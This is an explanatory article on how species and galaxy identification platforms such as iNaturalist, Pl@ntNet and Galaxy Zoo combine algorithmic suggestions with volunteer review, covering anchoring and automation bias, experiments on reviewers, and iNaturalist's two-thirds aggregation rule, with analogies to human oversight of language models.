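# What species and galaxy identification platforms can teach the design of AI oversight

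## How do an algorithm and a crowd identify things together?

In citizen science, members of the public do part of the research, usually by collecting or sorting observations. Several of the largest projects ask volunteers to identify what a picture shows, such as which species a beetle is or whether a galaxy has spiral arms. There are far more pictures than specialists could look at. Image-recognition software now does some of this work, so a record's final identification often comes partly from an algorithm and partly from the people who checked it.

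A suggestion is an answer that the algorithm proposes and a person sees before deciding. An identifier is any person who says what an image shows, whether a beginner or a museum specialist.

### One photograph on iNaturalist

iNaturalist is a free, nonprofit website and app where people post pictures and sound recordings of wild organisms and help one another name them. The site's front page, iNaturalist's *A Community for Naturalists*, gives its size as more than 300 million observations and more than 550,000 species. An observation is one person's record of one organism at one place and time. The example on the front page is an emerald glass frog on a leaf, which a user called tiwane photographed in Sarapiquí, Costa Rica, on the evening of 25 March 2023. Someone who met such a frog today would go through roughly the following steps.

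The observer points the phone at the frog, and the AI Camera in iNaturalist's app starts suggesting names before the observer takes a picture. iNaturalist instructs observers to press the button once the suggestion seems right. The app then shows a list of suggestions. The observer taps the checkmark next to one, but can first open a page with more about the species, such as a map of where it occurs. The model that runs live on the phone is a slightly simplified version of the one on the website, according to iNaturalist's July 2026 update.

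Two models produce the list. One compares the picture with what it has learned from earlier pictures. The other, the Geomodel, predicts where each taxon (any named biological group, such as a species, genus or family) occurs. iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?* explains that, by default, the list includes only taxa that look similar and that the Geomodel predicts for the area. If no taxon meets both conditions, the app lists lookalikes from anywhere. The observer in Costa Rica would see a similar frog from another continent only if no local species resembled the picture.

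When the observer taps a suggestion, it becomes the record's first identification. On the website, a small icon marks it as having come from the list. As iNaturalist's *How can I tell if someone selected a computer vision suggestion?* acknowledges, the icon does not show whether the observer followed the machine or already knew the frog and used the list to save typing. This makes the machine's influence hard to measure from the platform's own records.

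A record with a date, map coordinates and a photo or sound of a wild organism counts as "verifiable" and is labelled "Needs ID". Any user can then add an identification without passing a test, and iNaturalist's *How to use the Identify Page* describes keyboard shortcuts for working through such records quickly. A second person sees the name the observer chose and can simply press "Agree". In *When should I agree with someone else's identification?*, iNaturalist asks people to do so only if they could name the organism themselves and rule out similar ones. It also asks them not to rely on AI tools alone or press the button to say thank you, but the button works the same way for people who ignore this guidance.

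If the second person agrees on the species, the frog record reaches Research Grade, iNaturalist's status for records whose identification has enough agreement among users. According to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, more than two-thirds of identifiers must agree on a species or a finer classification. Two people are enough, and a herpetologist's vote counts as much as a newcomer's, as *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm* (Lefort, Affouard and colleagues, 2024) notes in its comparison of platforms.

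An observation can lose Research Grade. The frog goes back to "Needs ID" if later identifiers disagree and the shared name moves back to the genus, or if users vote that it needs more identifications. A record drops to a lower status, "Casual", when users agree that the date or place looks wrong or that the organism was captive, or when someone has used AI to add or replace parts of the image. In one case the software itself casts a vote. It votes "not wild" on a new record if the county holds at least ten other observations of the same genus or a finer group and users have marked 80% or more of them as not wild.

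Finally, the frog's record goes into the training data for the next model. A species needs at least 100 photos and 60 observations to qualify, and iNaturalist takes no more than five photos from any single observation, according to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*. Records do not have to be Research Grade, but iNaturalist gives priority to those with a matching Community ID, the name that the users' identifications jointly support, and requires one for the photos it holds back for testing. It estimates each new model's accuracy by running it on 1,000 random Research Grade records from each group of organisms, excluding any records used in training. iNaturalist therefore uses its users' identifications both to train the model and to test it, and some of those identifications began as an earlier model's suggestions.

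Version 2.27 of iNaturalist's computer vision model, released on 7 January 2026, included 112,613 taxa, up from 111,435 in the previous version and about 55,000 in 2022 (loarie, 2026, *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*, iNaturalist blog). On 20 May, iNaturalist (2026) released a model with more than 1,300 new taxa, and it released another model in July. Adding the new taxa to the January count would not give the current total, because taxa also leave the model when taxonomists redraw a group or users correct old mistakes.

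Most of the visual model's taxa are species, so it covers roughly a fifth of the species on the platform. For the rest, it can suggest the genus or family at best, and a person has to identify the species.

### Pl@ntNet, Galaxy Zoo, camera traps and eBird

Pl@ntNet, which researchers at French institutes develop, does for plants much of what iNaturalist does for all organisms. It covers 85,000 species and has 9 million registered users, who have shared 30 million observations, according to Bourel, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API*. Two years earlier, Lefort and colleagues reported almost 46,000 species, 6 million users and 20 million observations. A user submits one or more pictures of a plant and gets a list of species, most probable first, with similar pictures from the database for comparison. The user may then share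 the observation under the machine's label or a different one. Other users vote on it, and Pl@ntNet gives more weight to users who have correctly identified more species. Observations that pass its thresholds go into the training set.

Users have sent Pl@ntNet's website and apps 1.4 billion queries, 221 million of them in 2025, but only about one query in fifty has become a public observation that other people can correct. Pl@ntNet also runs a service that lets other programs submit pictures directly. It handled more than 40 million requests in 2025, and no person has to look at any of the answers.

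Galaxy Zoo began in 2007, when Kevin Schawinski, a doctoral student in astronomy at Oxford, needed a large set of galaxies sorted by shape into spirals and ellipticals. He sorted 50,000 himself in seven twelve-hour days, about 5% of the images he had. Bit by Bit's *Galaxy Zoo*, part of a textbook on social research, describes how he and Chris Lintott then built a website where the public could sort the images. Volunteers trained for a few minutes and had to sort 11 of 15 test galaxies correctly before they began. More than 100,000 people produced over 40 million classifications, about 40 for each galaxy.

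Galaxy Zoo's first volunteers each looked at a single image and chose a category without seeing a machine's answer. The algorithms of the time did not sort galaxies well enough for research. In 2010, Manda Banerji and colleagues trained a neural network on the volunteers' classifications so that a computer could handle surveys too large for any crowd. Galaxy Zoo's later algorithms instead select the galaxies that people still need to classify.

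A camera trap is a camera that a passing animal sets off. Over weeks in a forest, it takes many pictures, a lot of them of moving grass, and any animals in them have to be identified. Some projects ask online volunteers to do this, and others use staff, a model or a mixture. *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026) describes one such picture from a reserve in Colombia. A general-purpose AI model identified the animal as a cacomistle (*Bassariscus sumichrasti*), a relative of the raccoon whose known range does not include Colombia, even though the model had the location. An expert, Juan Fernando Díaz Nieto, identified it as the small marsupial *Metachirus myosuros*. The case involved a specialist and no volunteers, but it is still a useful example.

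eBird collects birdwatchers' lists of the birds they have found, so many of its records have no photograph behind them. Lefort and colleagues describe its checks as a mixture of a checklist of species for each region, discussion among local experts and the observer's own history, including the number of species and checklists submitted and how many of that person's records drew a flag.

The number of people who judge each item varies widely across these platforms. Galaxy Zoo collected about 40 opinions on each galaxy. In the Pl@ntNet data that Lefort and colleagues analysed, covering south-western Europe, 823,251 users cast about 9 million votes on 6.7 million observations, or about 1.3 votes per observation. Many of those observations had only one human opinion, from the person who took the picture.

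### Who sees the machine's answer, and when

The platforms also differ in how the machine's answer reaches the people, and there are broadly three arrangements.

On iNaturalist and Pl@ntNet, the person sees the machine's suggestions before deciding. This is quick and helps beginners who would not know where to start, but it also means that the machine's mistake can be recorded as a person's identification. The second identifier on iNaturalist may not have looked at any suggestions, but the observer may well have taken the name already on the record from the machine's list.

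A platform can instead have the person and the machine answer separately, then merge their answers. This requires blind review, where reviewers cannot see earlier answers, human or machine. It takes more of people's time because they cannot build on those answers. Separate answers can also share a mistake. A network that learned from Galaxy Zoo's volunteers may repeat an error they tended to make, even though no volunteer ever saw its output. Lefort and colleagues explored counting Pl@ntNet's model as one more voter, but the answers being merged are not really separate, since the observer has normally seen the model's list before voting.

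Or the machine may only choose what people see. A model could discard the camera-trap frames it judges empty and pass the rest to volunteers without suggesting a species. eBird's regional checklists similarly flag unexpected birds for a closer look. The volunteers' answers are then free of the machine's influence, but nobody checks the pictures it discarded, so any animals it missed go unrecorded.

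### Three biases

Psychologists have names for several ways an earlier answer or belief can mislead a reviewer. The Colombian camera-trap picture can illustrate three of them if we imagine other reviewers in place of the expert who got it right.

- **Anchoring** is the pull of the first answer seen on the answer a person then gives. A reviewer reads "cacomistle", doubts it, and settles on some other member of the raccoon family. Without the first answer the same reviewer might have started among the marsupials. Another person's guess can have this effect as easily as a machine's.
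- **Automation bias** is accepting a machine's answer without giving contrary evidence its due. The reviewer knows that cacomistles do not live in Colombia and enters "cacomistle" anyway, on the assumption that the software must have picked up on something.
- **Confirmation bias** is favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who has long suspected that there are cacomistles in the reserve notices the long tail and passes over the shape of the face. It needs no machine and no earlier answer.

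All three reviewers might press the same button, so a record of who agreed with what cannot distinguish them. An experiment can partly do so by varying whether reviewers believe a wrong name came from a machine or a stranger. If they follow the wrong name more often when they believe it came from a machine, anchoring alone does not explain the difference.

### Where AI oversight comes in

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also depend on people's judgements. In a common form of training, a model writes several answers, reviewers say which are better, and the developer uses their choices to train the model further. This works less well as the answers get harder to judge. A reviewer can see that a poem doesn't rhyme, but may not be able to find the flaw in a long program or proof.

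Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. For example, a reviewer who cannot read 10,000 lines of code might use a second model to flag suspicious passages, then read only those.

To test whether such a method works, researchers need cases where somebody knows the right answer. In a test called sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model and experts then score the result. For example, people with no medical training might use a model to answer medical questions, and doctors would mark the answers. The name comes from the model's position between the two groups, more capable at the task than the non-experts and less reliable than the experts. A botanist who marks the names that beginners chose with Pl@ntNet's help does much the same job as those doctors.

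The platforms are comparable to AI oversight because in both, a model proposes an answer, people of mixed skill review it, and their verdict trains the next model. iNaturalist has done this in public, with a record of who said what about each picture. But people who check a chatbot's legal advice may not behave like people who check the name of a frog, so findings from iNaturalist or Pl@ntNet apply to AI oversight only by analogy unless someone has run a similar test on people reviewing the work of language models.

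## Does seeing the machine's suggestion change what a reviewer decides?

A clean test of anchoring would split people at random into two groups, show both the same photographs and give only one group the machine's suggestions. The researchers would then count how often each group chose the machine's species when it was wrong. The closest experiments each have part of this design. A study of bumblebee photographs compared people with and without suggestions but did not assign them at random. An experiment with company emissions figures assigned people at random, but all saw suggestions. A small experiment with birds varied what people did before the suggestion appeared.

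Together they indicate that suggestions help people on average, and that people who know little about the subject have trouble noticing the wrong ones.

### Bumblebees with and without suggestions

Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Image Recognition as a “Dialogic AI Partner” Within Biodiversity Citizen Science*, studied a website where anyone could practise identifying the UK's 22 bumblebee species. From 2014, visitors used an identification key that showed a photograph, a set of features such as the order of the stripes on the thorax, and the full list of species. When a visitor ticked a feature, the site shaded out the species that lacked it, but the visitor could still choose them. Visitors could also move the mouse over a species to see a description and tips for telling it from similar bees.

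In 2020 the researchers added an image-recognition model. The three species it rated most likely appeared above the list, with tips for telling them apart. Ticking a feature also removed any suggestion that did not match, and the next most likely match moved up. The visitor could accept a suggestion or pick any other species on the list. In both versions, a pop-up then showed whether the answer was right and how to do better.

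The model was trained first on iNaturalist pictures and then on 17,371 bumblebee photographs submitted by the public. It was mediocre, ranking the correct species first for 51.9% of held-out photographs and in its top three for 69.5%. Visitors did not know these figures.

The easy test set had 49 photographs of 12 mostly common species, which a beginner might meet in a garden, and the difficult set had 35 photographs of 21 species, some very rare. Accuracy means agreement with the experts' identification. The figures in the last two rows of the table are the starting figures plus the reported gains.

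| Who decides | Easy set | Difficult set |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 58.5% | 45.4% |
| Person with the key only | 64.4% | 46.7% |
| Person with the key and suggestions | 68.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, taking the person's answer into account | 77.4% | 50.4% |

People scored 3.8 points higher with suggestions on the easy set and 12.5 points higher on the difficult one. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between users and between photographs, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times as high with suggestions, a difference chance would rarely produce.

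The gain was larger on the difficult set even though the model was worse there, probably because people and the model could make up for each other's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues split the photographs by whether the model's original three suggestions included the right species. On the difficult set, people using only the key got 50% right when the suggestions included the right species and 59% when they did not, so the photographs the model missed were not especially hard for people. On the easy set, people using the key got 65% right when the suggestions included the right species and only 35% when they did not. People and the model had trouble with the same photographs there, so there was less to gain from combining them.

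When the right answer was among the three suggestions, showing them raised accuracy from 65% to 69% on the easy set and from 50% to 65% on the difficult set. When the right answer was missing, accuracy rose from 35% to 41% on the easy set and stayed at 59% on the difficult set. Both figures should have fallen if people had simply followed the wrong suggestions.

People did not finish much sooner with the suggestions either. They took about 31 seconds per picture with the key or with suggestions that left out the right species, and about 29 seconds with suggestions that included it. These differences were small enough to be chance. Visitors therefore seem to have kept examining the bee after the model gave them three names, though the timings cannot show what they were looking at.

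### Person, model or both

The site recorded the visitor's choice as the answer. Sharma and colleagues also used the same identifications to work out what would have happened under two other rules.

Under the first rule, the model picks the species, but the person's answer limits the choice. The researchers sorted the 22 bee species into five groups of lookalikes. The final identification is the first of the model's three suggestions that belongs to the same group as the person's answer. If none does, the person's answer stands.

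This rule beat the person's own choice by about nine points on the easy set but did worse than the person by about the same margin on the difficult set. A model that has seen many photographs of common bees and few of rare ones is likely to misidentify a rare bee as its common lookalike, and under this rule that mistake can override a person's correct answer. A project set up to find rare bees would be unwise to adopt it.

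The second rule combines the two answers with Bayes' theorem, which says how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. For each species H, it starts from the prior odds, O(H), which reflect how common the species is in the data. It then multiplies them by one factor for the person's answer, E₁, and one for the model's, E₂:

O(H | E₁, E₂) = O(H) × Λ(E₁ | H) × Λ(E₂ | H)

Each factor Λ(E | H) is the probability of getting answer E if the bee is species H, divided by the probability of getting it if the bee is not. The researchers estimated these probabilities from tables of how often users and the model had given each name to each species. They added one to every count so that mistakes not yet seen would not have a probability of zero. They then chose the species with the highest odds as the identification.

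An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose a rare bee makes up one record in twenty, so its prior odds are 1 to 19. Users give its name to 60% of the photographs that show it and to 3% of the others, so a user's answer of "rare bee" multiplies the odds by 20. In this case the user says it is the rare bee and the model says it is a common one. But the model is known to confuse the two. It gives the common name to 30% of the rare bee's photographs and to 20% of all the others, so its answer multiplies the odds by 1.5. The final odds are 30 to 19 in favour of the rare bee. The model's answer slightly strengthened the case for the user's identification, even though the two disagreed, because the model tends to mistake the rare bee for the common one.

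Sharma and colleagues tested the Bayesian rule on identifications they had left out when estimating the factors, and it was right 66% of the time over both sets together. Weighting the figures in the table by the number of identifications made with suggestions gives roughly 63% for the person and about the same for the model, so combining them added perhaps three percentage points. The rule can also be used to find uncertain verdicts. For 91.8% of the images, it made one species more likely than all the others together, and 70.3% of those verdicts were right. A project could send the other images to an expert.

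The formula treats the person's answer and the model's as independent evidence, but the person had already seen the model's suggestions. If someone gives a wrong name because the model proposed it, the calculation counts the same mistake twice and gives that name too high a probability. The gain in accuracy is real for this website, but the odds probably overstate how much evidence the two answers provide together.

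### Why people may still have anchored

The figure of 59% with and without suggestions is the best evidence in the study against anchoring, and it is weaker than it looks.

Nobody assigned visitors to a version. Those who used the key alone mostly came before the change in 2020, and those who saw suggestions came after it. Of the 849 people who took part on the easy set, only 48 used the version with suggestions. If later visitors knew more about bees or tried harder, their accuracy would have risen anyway, which could have hidden any harm from wrong suggestions. The statistical model allows for differences between users, but it can't compare a person's results across versions if that person used only one.

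Visitors could also switch the suggestions off, but they kept them on for 83% of identifications on the easy set and 85% on the difficult one. People who turned them off may have distrusted the model or known bees well, so the figures with suggestions come from people who chose to keep them on.

Differences of a few points deserve little weight here, because the model left out the right species on only 18 photographs, eight easy and ten difficult. If visitors saw all the pictures about equally often, the 41% on the easy set comes from about 125 identifications and the 59% on the difficult set from about 270. By a rough calculation, each before-and-after comparison is uncertain by around nine points either way. The rise of six points could be chance, and there could have been a real fall of several points where the result was level. The reported percentages also don't quite fit together. People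 using the key on the difficult set scored 46.7% overall, lower than both the 50% and the 59% for its two parts, so the researchers presumably averaged over different units, such as users in one place and identifications in another.

A photograph counted as a failure if the right species was missing from the original three suggestions, but visitors could still bring that species up by ticking the right stripes in the feature filters. Some people in the "missing" group therefore had the right answer in front of them before they decided. The average also includes both people helped by the filters and tips and people misled by the wrong names, and these effects can cancel out. To separate them, the researchers would have to report how often people chose the species that the model wrongly proposed, both when they saw the suggestions and when they didn't.

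There may have been no anchoring on this website, but the conditions there made it unusually easy to resist. Visitors had come to learn, had a key in front of them and found out after every picture whether they had been right. An observer on iNaturalist has none of this unless another user writes a correction.

### When people accept a wrong suggestion

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people recruited online checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. (Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 the electricity it buys and Scope 3 the rest of its supply chain.) The rules for a valid answer were at the bottom of the screen. The researchers wrote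 the sentences themselves instead of using an AI, so that they could control which ones were wrong. They copied the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task in earlier work.

Everyone checked ten tables. The researchers varied three things independently, which made eight groups:

- whether people who called a figure wrong also had to enter the right one;
- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong;
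- whether the most accurate tenth would get a bonus of £0.75.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. For everyone, four of those suggestions were wrong and three were right.

The bonus made no difference. Neither did whether the first three figures were right, although the researchers had expected a good or bad start to influence later decisions. This is some evidence against a lasting first impression of the machine, but participants had to judge for themselves whether those figures were right, and anyone who missed the errors had no reason to form a bad impression.

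People who had to supply the correct figure called fewer suggestions wrong. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. The extra work therefore made people less likely to object without making them less accurate overall. If the review is meant to catch the machine's mistakes, a reviewer who misses more of them is less useful, even with fewer false alarms and the same overall accuracy.

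Participants' attitudes towards AI mattered more than any of the three things the researchers varied. A week before the task, many participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with a more favourable view accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more of the right figures. These differences held after Beck and colleagues allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. The link is only a correlation, because researchers cannot assign people their attitudes, and more than half the participants had not taken the survey. Those people performed much like the ones who favoured AI.

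The type of error made the largest difference. People caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had supposedly garbled a number and about 77% of those in which the number came from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those they had to understand the rules to recognise. In one table, from the phone company BlackBerry, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know that there are two ways to count Scope 2 emissions, and only 21% of people handled it properly.

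Automation bias does not easily explain these last two figures. On the BlackBerry table, most people wrongly overruled the machine rather than deferring to it. Many of those who accepted a suggestion that broke the rules may have checked it carefully and found nothing wrong. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it cannot show how many people would have made the same mistake alone. It suggests that telling reviewers to pay more attention would help most with errors they can already recognize.

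### What users of a bird app do

Interviews with birdwatchers are consistent with this. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's free app for identifying birds from photographs and sound recordings. Most were impressed with it and thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten, but they did not accept every answer. They were warier when the app named a bird that was rare in the area, or when the bird was one of the small brown ones that even ornithologists mix up. Some compared the bill shape in their picture with the app's reference photographs. Some would not accept a bird identified by its song until they had seen it, and others asked more experienced birders online. A few set aside any answer they could not confirm.

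Nearly all of these checks require some knowledge of birds. Three participants who knew little about birds said they could not judge how accurate the app was. One of them said that "as far as I know, it's been perfect", and added that they did not know enough to notice a mistake. A person like that may be willing to check the app's suggestions but unable to do so.

Kim and colleagues interviewed keen users, chosen for their range of experience, about their own habits. People tend to remember the times they checked. The interviews are good evidence of how a conscientious user checks a suggestion, but we can infer little from them about how often an ordinary user does so.

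### Who relies on suggestions on iNaturalist

On iNaturalist, people who took the picture are the most likely to use the machine's suggestions. Campbell and colleagues found in *Identifying the identifiers* (2023) that by the end of 2021, observers were choosing nearly half of the identifications on their own records from the machine's list. People who identified other users' records chose from the list far less often.

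If an observer picks the wrong beetle from the machine's list, the next person to look at the record will probably not be working from the same list. They may know the group or own a field guide, and they may have come to that page because they are good at beetles. Review by someone whose knowledge came from elsewhere limits how far the machine's mistakes spread, and it is the best protection the platform has against them.

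But the second person nearly always sees the name on the record, so the machine can still influence them through the observer. The observer's identification counts as one of the two needed for Research Grade, so if the observer accepted the machine's suggestion, one hurried agreement can make the record look as though two people had checked it.

The share of observers' identifications that depended on the machine could be higher or lower than half. Some observers choose from the list only to save typing, and others read the suggestions and then type the name, which leaves no icon.

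The safeguard also depends on having enough people to do the second check. WA Naturalists' *iNaturalist in Action* (2026), a naturalists' club's digest of iNaturalist news, summarises a survey of identifiers that the platform ran in December 2025. Identifiers felt overwhelmed by the number of records and said there were too few identifiers to cope. They also complained about the time it took to correct the image-recognition model's wrong suggestions. Even so, when they rated how much they enjoyed identifying, the most common score was 8 out of 10.

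### The "Agree" button

In the emissions experiment, reviewers could mark the machine's answer correct with one click, but marking it wrong sometimes took more work. iNaturalist has the same imbalance. An identifier who accepts the name on a record presses "Agree", while one who thinks it is wrong has to find and enter another name, and may have to defend it. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that this should make identifiers object less often. Nobody has run the same experiment on iNaturalist, where identifiers are volunteers who care about the organisms, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

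iNaturalist did once try to make agreement harder, for a different reason. iNaturalist's *less agreeable observations more agreeable text formatting* announced that the website would no longer show the button on records that had already reached Research Grade. Users could still add an identification by typing the name. The author of the announcement wanted to discourage people from adding a fourth or fifth identification to a record that did not need one. He suspected that many did it to climb the site's leaderboards, which rank people by their number of identifications, and he hoped the change would also reduce agreements that people add as a way of saying thank you.

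Some users were glad of it. They were tired of notifications about yet another person agreeing, and they knew how hard it is to correct a wrong name once many people have agreed with it. One pointed to a dragonfly photograph where so many people had agreed on a wrong species that 21 correct identifications, by that user's count, had still not restored the right one. Since iNaturalist requires more than two-thirds of identifiers to agree, each careless agreement with a wrong name takes more than two correct identifications to undo.

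Many of the most active identifiers objected, and their replies showed how much they relied on that button for ordinary checking. Specialists used it to look for mistakes in records that had already reached Research Grade. One, who described himself as the world expert on his group, compared it to the label a botanist adds to a herbarium specimen to show who has confirmed its name. A frog identifier checked confirmed and unconfirmed records together because people so often mix up green frogs and bullfrogs. Someone who checks Florida's grasshoppers and their relatives every day found that the work took nearly twice as long without the button. A regional coordinator in southern Africa expected his work on proteas to take three to five times longer, and said that on a slow connection each name could take five seconds to appear in the menu.

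Others said that iNaturalist had removed the "Agree" button from the wrong place. It remained on records with a single identification, where one thoughtless click creates a Research Grade record. Several described how an identifier names the organism and the observer presses "Agree" without knowing what it is, so the record appears to reflect two people's opinions but reflects only one.

The change did not last. In iNaturalist's *Blog Post Discussion*, a forum thread about the December 2025 survey, a user recalled that it was made in 2020, was unpopular and lasted only a couple of days. If that one person's memory is right, there was too little time to learn whether identifications had become more accurate or merely fewer. One commenter had proposed measuring both for a month before deciding.

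Five years later, the iNaturalist forum thread was still full of the same complaint. One identifier called the thank-you agreements a disaster and said most of the notifications they received were of this kind. They admitted to sometimes making mistakes and disliked that most records reached Research Grade on a single serious opinion, because nobody would catch those mistakes. Another had almost stopped identifying, partly because a beginner with no idea what was in the picture could accept the first name offered and turn it into a Research Grade record.

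Some experienced identifiers work around the problem. Some remember which people agree with everything, and delete their own identification once such a person has copied it. Some write the name in a comment, which has no button for agreeing. Others vote to take the record out of Research Grade temporarily. All of this takes effort, and they can only do it when they notice the agreement. Many of the busiest have turned off notifications of agreements because there were too many, so they never see the careless ones.

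Two proposals in the thread specifically address observers who agree with identifications of their own records. One would remove the button for them but keep it for everyone else. They could still agree by typing the name, which is easy for someone who has learned it and a small nuisance for someone who is just being polite. The other would create a higher status for records that two people other than the observer had identified, with an exception for observers who know the group well. This would require more identifications from people who are already short of time.

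These accounts cannot show how common blind agreement is, because the people who write in such a thread identify a great deal and have seen most of the site's bad habits. They also mostly describe observers deferring to an expert, not to a machine. For the data, it makes little difference whom someone copied, since an agreement that adds no knowledge counts as much as one that does. Nor can anyone checking the records later assume that people will add their opinion wherever they have one. When iNaturalist asked volunteers to help estimate its accuracy, it acknowledged that some dislike adding an identification to a Research Grade record because they do not want a reputation for piling on. It also let the volunteers in those audits see one another's answers.

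### Answering before seeing the suggestion

If the first answer people see pulls them towards it, an obvious remedy is for the site to show the photograph and have them commit to a name before it reveals the model's suggestion. *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* (Gomez, Unberath and Huang, 2023) cites 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that making people decide first, or making them wait for the suggestion, reduced their overreliance on an AI.

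On a platform like iNaturalist, recording people's answers before and after they see the machine's suggestion also lets anyone count how often the suggestion changed their minds and whether the change was for the better, which the icon doesn't show.

This arrangement takes more time. In the bumblebee study, people needed about half a minute to identify the bee in a picture using the key, and here they would do that first and then weigh the suggestion as well. Half a minute per picture adds up for somebody who reviews hundreds of records in an evening. People may also grow attached to their first answer and keep it when the model is right, which would replace anchoring on the machine with confirmation bias.

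Asking people to decide first also assumes, as Gomez and colleagues point out, that they know something about the subject. Someone who has photographed an unfamiliar beetle may only be able to type "beetle". That answer is honest and may be useful, but it hardly prepares them to judge whether the model has the right species. Answering first is likely to help most when people know enough to have an opinion but not enough to be sure of it.

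The equivalent for the second identifier is blind review, which hides the name already on the record. The complaints about the "Agree" button give some idea of how much extra time this would take. Identifiers who had to type each name instead of clicking said their work took, or would take, two to five times as long, even though they could still see the earlier answers.

### Describing the picture to the AI

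In another approach, the person tells the machine what they can see before it makes a suggestion. A beginner who cannot name a bird can usually say that it has a grey back and a white ring round its eye. Looking that closely might help the person tell whether the suggestion fits.

Gomez and colleagues tested this with 28 people, mostly graduate students, who knew very little about birds. In a short test beforehand, they identified fewer than one bird in five on average. Each person then saw 24 photographs, eight under each of three arrangements. In one, they pressed a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they described at least three of the bird's features using a menu before seeing the suggestion. In the third, they did the same, but the AI told them which features to describe. After each suggestion, they said whether they agreed, disagreed or were not sure.

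The AI was simulated: its suggestions were fixed in advance, and 15 of the 24 were correct. Because the suggestions were equally good under all three arrangements, any difference in how people responded came from the procedure.

People accepted 34% of the AI's suggestions when they simply asked for them, 50% when they had described the bird on their own, and 48% when the AI had guided the description. They accepted more suggestions after describing the bird, but were no better at telling which were correct. After describing it on their own, they accepted 71 of the 140 correct suggestions (51%) and 41 of the 84 wrong ones (49%). With the AI's guidance, they accepted 47% of the correct suggestions and 50% of the wrong ones.

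Describing the bird first roughly doubled the odds that people would accept a wrong suggestion, compared with just asking for the suggestion. The increase was statistically significant with guidance and just short of significant without it. People were also less likely to reject a correct suggestion, so describing the bird made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Once the suggestion appeared, they decided in between five and six seconds, compared with seven and a half when they had only asked for it. These times exclude the description, so the whole process was presumably slower.

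Three-quarters of the participants preferred the version with guidance, and they felt more like they were on a team with the AI. A developer who judged these designs by user satisfaction would pick the version with guidance, even though it led people to accept half of the wrong answers.

The bumblebee website also had people enter features, and there accuracy held steady or rose when the original suggestions were wrong. The most obvious difference is that the features people entered on the bumblebee site changed the suggestions. In the bird experiment they had no effect, and entering them only made the answer feel more trustworthy. On the bumblebee site, ticking the right stripes could bring up the correct bee, so a visitor's observations acted as a check on the model. But a visitor who misreads the stripes can remove the correct species from the suggestions, and the new list will then seem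 to confirm the mistake.

The bumblebee visitors also had descriptions of every species to compare with the photograph, and learned after each answer whether they were right, while the people in the bird experiment had no such feedback. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed. To find out which one matters, an experimenter would have to give the same beginners the same photographs, with a working filter for half of them and a sham one for the rest.

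## How do platforms turn conflicting identifications into one verdict?

When people give the same photograph different names, the platform needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns several identifications into one verdict. iNaturalist gives every user one vote and requires more than a simple majority. Pl@ntNet gives more weight to people who have correctly named more species. The two rules can produce different verdicts from the same identifications, and each platform trains its next model on its own verdicts.

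### iNaturalist's two-thirds rule

Until early 2014, the observer alone decided which name an iNaturalist record carried. Other people could add identifications, but the name didn't change unless the observer accepted one. According to iNaturalist's *Community identifications* (2014), some newcomers didn't realise the decision was theirs, and others posted a few pictures at an event and never came back, so their records stayed unnamed however many people had identified them. The site therefore introduced the Community ID, also called the Community Taxon.

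iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* sets out the current rule. It uses the whole tree of life instead of a flat list of species, so a person who names a species also votes for its genus, its family and every larger group that contains it. For each taxon that someone has named, and each group above it, the site calculates a score:

score = agreements / (agreements + disagreements + ancestor disagreements)

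For each taxon, an identification counts as an agreement if it names that taxon or anything inside it, and as a disagreement if it names something on a different branch of the tree. It counts as an ancestor disagreement if the person names a larger group and rejects the narrower name. The verdict is the most specific taxon that has at least two identifications and a score above two-thirds.

People who disagree about a species can still agree on a broader group. If two people say that a bee is species A and a third says it is species B, from the same genus, species A scores 2/3 and fails because the score must be above 2/3. All three people have in effect voted for the genus, so it scores 1 and becomes the verdict. If one person says kingsnake and another says rattlesnake, the same arithmetic gives the suborder Serpentes, which contains all snakes.

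Many records reach Research Grade with two identifications. One dissenter can pull such a record back to the genus, because the score falls to exactly 2/3 and it must be above that for the species to stand. If three people have already agreed, one dissenter leaves the score at 3/4 and the species stands. An expert can therefore stop a wrong name alone only by arriving before a third person agrees with it. iNaturalist acknowledges that the formula slightly favours dissent, explaining that "we've found that dissenters are often correct".

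### "I only know the genus"

In a tree of categories, unlike a flat list, a broader identification can be ambiguous. One person calls a beetle a seven-spotted ladybird, and the next adds "ladybird family". The second person may mean "I can't tell which ladybird this is" or "it's a ladybird, but not that one". Only the second meaning should count against the species identification.

For years, iNaturalist counted every broader name added after a narrower one as disagreement. In *data quality assessment*, a 2011 discussion in the site's Google group, one of the site's developers was uneasy about a similar case. If someone labelled his unnamed rodent a mammal and he later identified it as a black rat, the other person would count as disagreeing with him, even though they were probably trying to help.

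iNaturalist's *Identification Disagreements Are Now Explicit* announced the remedy. Anyone who adds a broader name than the community's now has to choose whether they mean to disagree. Under the old system, "mammal" on a picture of a dog had meant "a mammal and not a dog". The author had rather liked this, because it pushed people who disagreed to be constructive, but it had confused too many users.

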